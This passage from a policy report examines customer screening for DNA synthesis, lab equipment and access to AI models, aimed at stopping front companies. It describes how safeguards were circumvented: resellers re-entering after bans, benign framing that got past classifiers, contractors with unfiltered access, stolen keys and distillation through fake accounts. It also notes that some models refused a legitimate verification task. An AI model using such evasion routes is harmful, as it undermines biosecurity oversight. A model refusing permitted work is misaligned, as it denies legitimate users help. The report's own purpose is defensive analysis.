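Test purchases show how uneven voluntary screening has been. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt describes a test in which his laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 in the industry's main screening consortium, and only one spotted a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to DC Journal. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* reports that its authors bought a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome in 2025 and the seller asked no questions. Fragments are far from a working virus, and both tests came before the new US policy. But they suggest that many sellers never got as far as seriously checking the customer, so even a lone buyer might have passed.

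Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Large suppliers also handle far more orders than small ones, so the share of suppliers that screen may differ from the share of orders screened. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

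Cost is one reason for the gap. Acelas and colleagues report that, averaged over all gene-length orders, checking the customer costs £0.95 and checking the sequence costs £0.10. They tested whether AI could do some of the work, using 41 profiles based on real researchers, some of them at institutions under US restrictions. The best model was correct on 90.2% of the points it checked and human experts on 89.0%, too small a difference to be meaningful. AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, including a human's final decision, compared with $14.04 for a human working alone. The models predate November 2025, so newer ones should be better or cheaper. Several other models refused the task because they misclassified it as a biosecurity risk.

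The test did not include anyone pretending to run a business. The AI had to confirm facts such as where a person worked and whether a sanctions list named the institution. Most of the facts a working front company gave would be correct, so these results are weak evidence of whether AI could recognise one. AI checks could still help by giving staff more time for the few customers whose ownership or orders need careful review.

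Economic studies favour compulsory rules. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compared voluntary guidance, a condition on public funding and an EU-wide legal duty. Peresson and Stadler report that, in RAND's model, the legal duty yields €4.6 billion in benefits a year, about €6 for every €1 spent, while voluntary measures yield €193 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites a British estimate of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. These estimates depend on guesses about how often attacks would happen and how many screening would stop. RAND's ranking of the three policies is more believable than the exact sums, because a rule that covers every seller should prevent more attacks than a rule that careless sellers can ignore.

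### Dual-use equipment

Most factory and laboratory machines will work for whoever owns them, so sellers and governments rely on promises and inspections. In an end-use certificate, the buyer states what the goods are for and where they will stay, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. For sensitive exports, the buyer's government may have to sign as well. A false certificate gives prosecutors clear evidence of deceit, but the certificate does not stop a company willing to lie.

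Site visits can check whether the claims on the certificate are true. Officials can visit before granting a licence or after delivery, and a manufacturer's engineers often have reason to go, to install or service a machine. A visit would immediately expose a lone buyer with no real premises, but a middle-tier company would have a plant to show, as Imhausen did in Hong Kong. The inspector therefore has to confirm that a particular machine is there and doing the stated work, which requires technical knowledge and usually the host government's consent. Under a policy announced in October 2022, the US Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company if that company's government blocks a visit for 60 days.

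The new US policy adds a safeguard for benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. NTI reports that the machines must not run any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This checks what the owner makes long after the sale, which an end-use certificate cannot do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted by 王, pointed out that the requirement covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require this.

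### Proposals aimed at capable buyers

Ownership registers would help sellers check who controls a company, a step that small buyers rarely test. Britain has published the names of people who control companies since 2016, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that opening such registers to the general public violated privacy rights, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners. To protect privacy, an official body could tell sellers whether an owner raises concern without revealing the person's details. Even a perfect register would miss some front companies, because a sect's loyal follower can be a company's true owner and still take orders from the sect.

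Shared records of refused orders would stop a buyer from trying the next seller. Governments in the Australia Group already tell one another when they refuse an export licence, and consult before approving a similar sale. Private sellers in most of these markets have no equivalent. They have good reasons to be cautious about sharing records, since an order can reveal a customer's unreleased product, and one mistaken refusal could lead other sellers to turn away an honest start-up. The new US policy avoids part of the problem by sending reports on flagged DNA orders to federal authorities instead of competitors. A record that held only the buyer's identity and the reason for refusal, with an expiry date and a right of appeal, would protect trade secrets and innocent customers better than sharing full orders.

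Post-delivery checks suit the middle tier because its projects tend to last for years. If inspectors visited 5% of buyers at random each year, a three-year project would have only a 14% chance of a visit (1 − 0.95³). If they instead visited 30% of the buyers of the most sensitive goods each year, the chance for a project buying those goods would rise to 66%. A visit would not always expose the project, but Aum Shinrikyo suspended its weapons work when it expected a raid. Inspections are expensive, though, and companies fear that visitors will see confidential processes. Companies would worry less about officials bound by secrecy than about a supplier's staff, who may also work with the companies' rivals.

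Brokers and resellers need their own duty to check customers, because the manufacturer may never deal with the person who uses the product. Carter and colleagues found that screening sales made through resellers is the least developed part of customer screening for DNA. Existing methods depend heavily on what resellers volunteer about their customers. The industry protocol asks suppliers to sell only to resellers that agree to identify the final user, and NTI wants US law to cover resellers and machine makers directly. These duties would mainly burden researchers in countries that depend on a few local resellers, especially if a small firm stopped selling sensitive products to avoid the paperwork.

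Small laboratories generally have the most to lose from stricter checks. A large company can employ a compliance officer, but a start-up or community laboratory may have no formal biosafety committee to vouch for it. Carter and colleagues note that some highly reputable research institutes don't have one either. Peresson and Stadler propose grants for smaller organisations, longer deadlines and lighter audits where the risk is low. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to free screening tools in response to the related fear that big suppliers will use regulation to drive out small ones. It also argues that one standard for everybody would remove the advantage that careless sellers now have.

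The EESC, a committee that advises EU lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, proposes licensing the users who may receive sensitive biotechnology products, an idea taken from the drug-precursor rules (EESC, 2026). One thorough check could then replace many shallow ones, and honest laboratories would not have to prove themselves to every seller. But a front company that obtained a licence would then face fewer questions than it does now. To limit that risk, a licence would have to expire if the company changed owners or its line of work, and sellers would still have to report orders that did not fit the company's work.

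## Customer checks on access to AI models

An AI developer that runs its own model should have a better chance than a chemical supplier of catching a front company, provided it knows who the customer is and has records of earlier questions. The developer can check a customer's questions, compare them with earlier ones and end the service partway through a project, while the supplier may never learn what a customer did with a delivery.

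### How developers control access

Classifiers are the most general control, because they check every user's questions and the model's answers. Account checks concern the person or company asking, and may cover anything from an email address and a payment card to a company's registration. Regional limits exclude whole countries. Data retention means storing conversations for a while so that staff or software can review them, although some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps nothing. Trusted access relaxes some filters for customers who pass closer vetting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes both classifiers and such exemptions among its standard protections.

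Anthropic combined all of these in 2026. When a biology question triggers the broad filter on Fable 5, the system redirects it to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic deliberately made the filter too broad because developing a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the filter's training rules and retrained the filter on them, which cut redirected biology questions by about 85% in its tests. The change mainly helped people who ask about symptoms, test results or basic biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Fable is of little use to professional biologists.

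Those who need more can apply for Mythos. Because Mythos is the same model as Fable, vetting changes only what it will help with.

| Model | Who can use it | What happens to a professional biology question |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | The public, in supported countries | The system redirects it to an Opus model |
| Opus | The public, in supported countries | The model answers unless narrower filters against known weapons block it |
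| Mythos | Vetted organisations | The model answers, under safeguards designed for research |

Anthropic runs one verification programme for security teams and another for the life sciences, which it developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that the life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, but that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Life scientists could apply for the newest version by November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The government has also controlled access directly. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that an export ban kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for weeks, which the administration tied to cybersecurity concerns. After lifting the ban, the administration still restricted Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

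By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days. For businesses that object, Anthropic has developed a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and monitors it automatically. The customer's own staff carry out any human review by default. That is sensible when the danger is a rogue employee at an honest company. If the company itself is the danger, its staff would be reviewing their own misconduct, so the protection would depend on what the automatic monitoring reports to Anthropic.

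OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. An institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI reviews the institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers. Google has similarly restricted access to individual scientific tools. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, but gave the trained weights only to academics who applied for them. The terms also keep the weights from rivals of Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery sister company, so they are not purely a safety measure. In February 2025 Google offered its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses,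 to research organisations through a trusted tester programme.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models should refuse, proposes a more uniform system. Developers would refuse the most dangerous requests from everyone, allow a second category only for verified scientists whose institutions supervise them, and leave ordinary biology unrestricted. Even verified scientists would face limits on the most dangerous pathogens. Other fields already verify users through their institutions, but as of July 2026 nobody had done this systematically for AI and biology.

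### Why filters alone fit this tier badly

A classifier works from the text of a conversation, and a skilled team's questions read much like ordinary science. A toxicologist at a front company might spend a month asking about the same molecules as a toxicologist at an honest drug company. The companies differ in who owns them, whether they have a legitimate reason to do this work, and how their questions develop over time.

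Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 companies using a model for advanced biology is a front, and that a filter flags 20% of fronts and 20% of honest companies. A flagged company is then no more likely than any other to be a front. Now suppose a check on the institution finds a discrepancy, such as a missing laboratory, at half of the fronts and 1% of the honest companies. A company that fails this check has about a one in 200 chance of being a front. If it also shows a suspicious pattern of use, which occurs at 40% of fronts and 2% of honest companies, the chance rises to about one in eleven, high enough to justify a visit. This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent, in which case 30% of fronts would pass both checks. In practice the share would be higher, because a careful front would probably pass both.

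Most of the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report concern state-linked researchers, who may have meant no harm. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was planned for a military institute. The subject and the military affiliation led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a reseller platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The classifier flagged the request, but staff needed to know about the institution to see why it mattered.

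In another case, the filters kept a researcher from using the stronger models during several weeks of work on a dangerous virus, so the researcher turned to the weakest ones, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. Filters were much less effective in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour, and no classifier stopped it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two researchers redesigned toxins, largely for medical purposes, and met little resistance. The classifier was working as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep known weapons away from novices. One of the two also asked Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports, which a reviewer would find suspicious whatever the purpose of the research.

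Anthropic concluded that in highly technical areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities. Anthropic sells such access and so benefits from this conclusion, but the toxin cases support it.

Companies can also present dangerous work as drug development, and their own scientists may believe it. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A front company could likewise employ honest chemists, and vetting them individually would find nothing wrong.

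Other parts of these cases apply less well to private companies. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, a rule that a company registered in the United States or Europe would not break. Anthropic also learned a lot from the grant applications and progress reports that state-funded scientists have to write for their funders. A private company with its own money would write fewer such documents, though the Moscow procurement manager's briefings show that businesses can be indiscreet too.

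A user's affiliation is weak evidence of misuse by itself. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning every user with a worrying employer would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong.

### Fifty thousand contractors without a filter

Contractors who rate and test a developer's models can have more freedom than any paying customer. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biology classifiers had failed on its contractor platforms for eleven months. The failure gave roughly 50,000 people unfiltered access. According to The Next Web, these contractors produced about 133 million exchanges, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but often too weakly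 to stop even a CB-1 attacker.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

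That is good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by a skilled group. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got in through a red-teaming job, and it read only 30 of the 378 transcripts from such jobs. All 30 were harmless, but that is still compatible with nearly one in ten of the rest being a problem. Because the search looked for harmful content, it could also have missed a chemist who asked only ordinary-looking questions.

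After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody stole the model's weights or reached customer data.

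Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". More worryingly, Anthropic itself concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

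Trusted access can have the same weakness, because developers often let an approved organisation choose its own users. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted plan that lets a verified laboratory head add other researchers in the laboratory. The risk under this plan is small because biologists and chemists still get only Opus-class models. If a programme for unrestricted models worked the same way, one careless or dishonest laboratory head could give access to people the developer had never checked.

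### Customer checks in cloud computing

Companies that rent out computers could also check who is using AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that cloud companies verify customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model, and report high-risk customers to the US government. Egan and Heim were concerned partly about export controls on AI chips, because a foreign buyer who could not import the chips could still rent them.

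In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the owners of foreign businesses, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not completed the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still described cloud companies' customer checks as inconsistent, and listed the lack of a binding system for verifying who gets access to models as a gap for regulators to fill.

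*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter checks than the draft rule. Customers would have to document their intended AI projects, and providers would log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers. The measures are meant to control who can train the most advanced models and to make a global pause in training possible.

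Few groups in the middle tier would want to train such a model. Using an existing one takes far less computing power, and a company with a few suitable machines can run it on its own premises. The Russian drone freelancers rented a graphics processing host to train their image recognition software, but the order was presumably too small to reach any threshold meant for frontier training. The 2024 draft would also have missed a front company registered in the United States, because it covered only foreign customers. Cloud checks could still help police identify a renter after an attack, but they are much weaker than checks by the developer at stopping a cult or cartel from getting expert advice.

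### Resellers, stolen accounts and downloaded models

A reseller hides the real user from the developer. After Anthropic banned the platform in its first biology case, the operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. A single strict developer can therefore lose the ability to monitor a dangerous customer without stopping the customer's work, unless its competitors have similar rules and share what they know. Anthropic shared its findings with the other laboratories affected.

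Stolen credentials can defeat even sound customer checks by letting somebody else use a vetted customer's account. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Trusted access makes this problem worse by creating accounts with fewer filters, which are more valuable to steal. A developer can limit the damage by tying each account to particular people and devices and investigating sudden changes in use, much as a bank does when somebody uses a customer's card in an unusual place.

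A real company with a hidden purpose can get access to AI models without a reseller or a stolen key. Checks on new customers will not catch a company that passes honestly and changes later, as H+H Metalform changed when Iraq secretly bought half of it.

None of these measures apply to open-weight models that users run on their own computers. One of the Chinese weapons developers, for example, ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Vetting therefore mainly delays a patient group until open models catch up. Developers and governments can use that time to find out what a new model can do and strengthen the checks on materials.

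Weak account checks can also shorten that delay. Since February 2026, Anthropic has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The companies collected Claude's answers on a huge scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. Some of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Anthropic's research suggests that copying can transfer dangerous biological abilities without the safeguards, even if few of the collected answers concern biology. Anthropic competes with these companies and has reason to stress the danger. If it is right, better identity checks on ordinary accounts would also help against groups that use the published models and never open an account.

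### What stricter vetting costs

The biology cases and the contractor gap both support stricter vetting. Anthropic's filters let through dual-use work that the company would have wanted to know more about, and it gave 50,000 people unfiltered access without knowing much about them. But nearly everyone who asks a model about toxins has a good reason, and extra checks would mostly burden these people.

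pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers at Fable 5's launch, when they learned that the model sent biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions to an older one. Anthropic was at the time promoting Fable as a tool for drug discovery.

Small laboratories have the most trouble proving that they are legitimate. OpenAI's programme is for institutions with service agreements, and Anthropic's discounted plan requires a principal investigator, or someone of similar standing, at an academic or nonprofit institution. A new company with four scientists lacks a well-known name and a compliance office to fill in the forms. Large institutions can also be slow to approve access. *After the Award* (2026) follows a laboratory at an American university that had already won access to an AI workspace. University policy required staff to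 consult the IT department before acquiring even a free AI product, so the laboratory's head asked for approval, proposing to use only public or otherwise unrestricted research information. Over the 18 days of the study, the only response among the documents was an automated receipt. The laboratory's head wrote the paper, and one case cannot show how common such delays are. But if developers ask institutions to vouch for their users, many requests will go to offices like this IT department.

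Researchers in poorer countries may have no way to apply. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only US organisations were eligible, so an epidemic laboratory in West Africa could not have got access however good its credentials. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners. Many infectious diseases are most common in the countries likely to wait longest, and scientists there may have fewer foreign colleagues or well-known funders to vouch for them. Excluding these scientists could also make monitoring worse, because some would turn to resellers or open-weight models, where the developer cannot see what they do.

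Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring. Biotechnology companies enter unpublished results and trade secrets into these systems, and hospitals may enter patients' information. A developer that stores this material could leak it or have to hand it to a court. But the reseller platform in Anthropic's first biology case used a service without data retention to hide what its users were doing. Keeping records for a fixed period, and restricting who may open them and why, is a reasonable compromise for the most dangerous capabilities, though it would be hard to justify for someone asking about a blood test.

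Strict vetting is easiest to justify if it covers only a small set of capabilities. *BioTIER* proposes this for biology, leaving most questions open to everyone. Chemistry needs the same approach, since chemical weapons are the ones that cults and armed groups have managed to make. But an industrial chemist's daily work may overlap with the dangerous questions even more than a biologist's does.

### What to verify about an organisation

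A company register shows that a company exists, but not whether it is a front. When Anthropic decides which scientists get free credits for its public models, it also considers the team's credentials, its affiliation with a research institution and whether the proposed work could enable harm. Access to restricted models should require at least these checks.

The most useful check is to establish who can give the organisation orders, including its legal owners and any main customer, lender or religious leader whom the staff obey. The people who ran Aum's purchasing companies could have shown valid registrations, but the important fact was their connection to Asahara. An applicant's own documents will rarely reveal such a connection, so the developer needs outside sources and should check again whenever ownership or management changes.

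It should then compare the request with what the organisation can do and has done. A company that wants help with toxicology should have a laboratory, or a contract with one, and scientists whose earlier work explains the interest. Publications, patents, regulatory filings and past customers are useful evidence because they take years to build up and involve outsiders. A front that bought an established firm would acquire that firm's record, so a recent sale followed by an interest in a new field deserves particular attention.

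The organisation should also name a specific project and someone independent who knows about it, such as a funder, a research partner or a regulator. "Drug discovery" is too vague to check. The developer can compare later use with the stated project. A team that said it was developing a painkiller, for example, would have to explain months of questions about large-scale production of something else. Honest research also changes direction, so the developer should ask the customer about a mismatch before considering a ban.

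The contractor gap is a reason to verify individual users as well. Each user should have a separate login, and the developer itself should check at least a sample of the users. Approval should expire after a year or at the end of the project.

Small laboratories need another way to meet these standards. A university, health ministry or larger company could sponsor a laboratory that has no biosafety committee, or a regional public health body could vet laboratories in countries that the developer knows little about. The developer could first grant access for a single project and monitor its use more closely than a large hospital's. Sponsors that vouched carelessly could lose their own access, which would give them a reason to take the job seriously.
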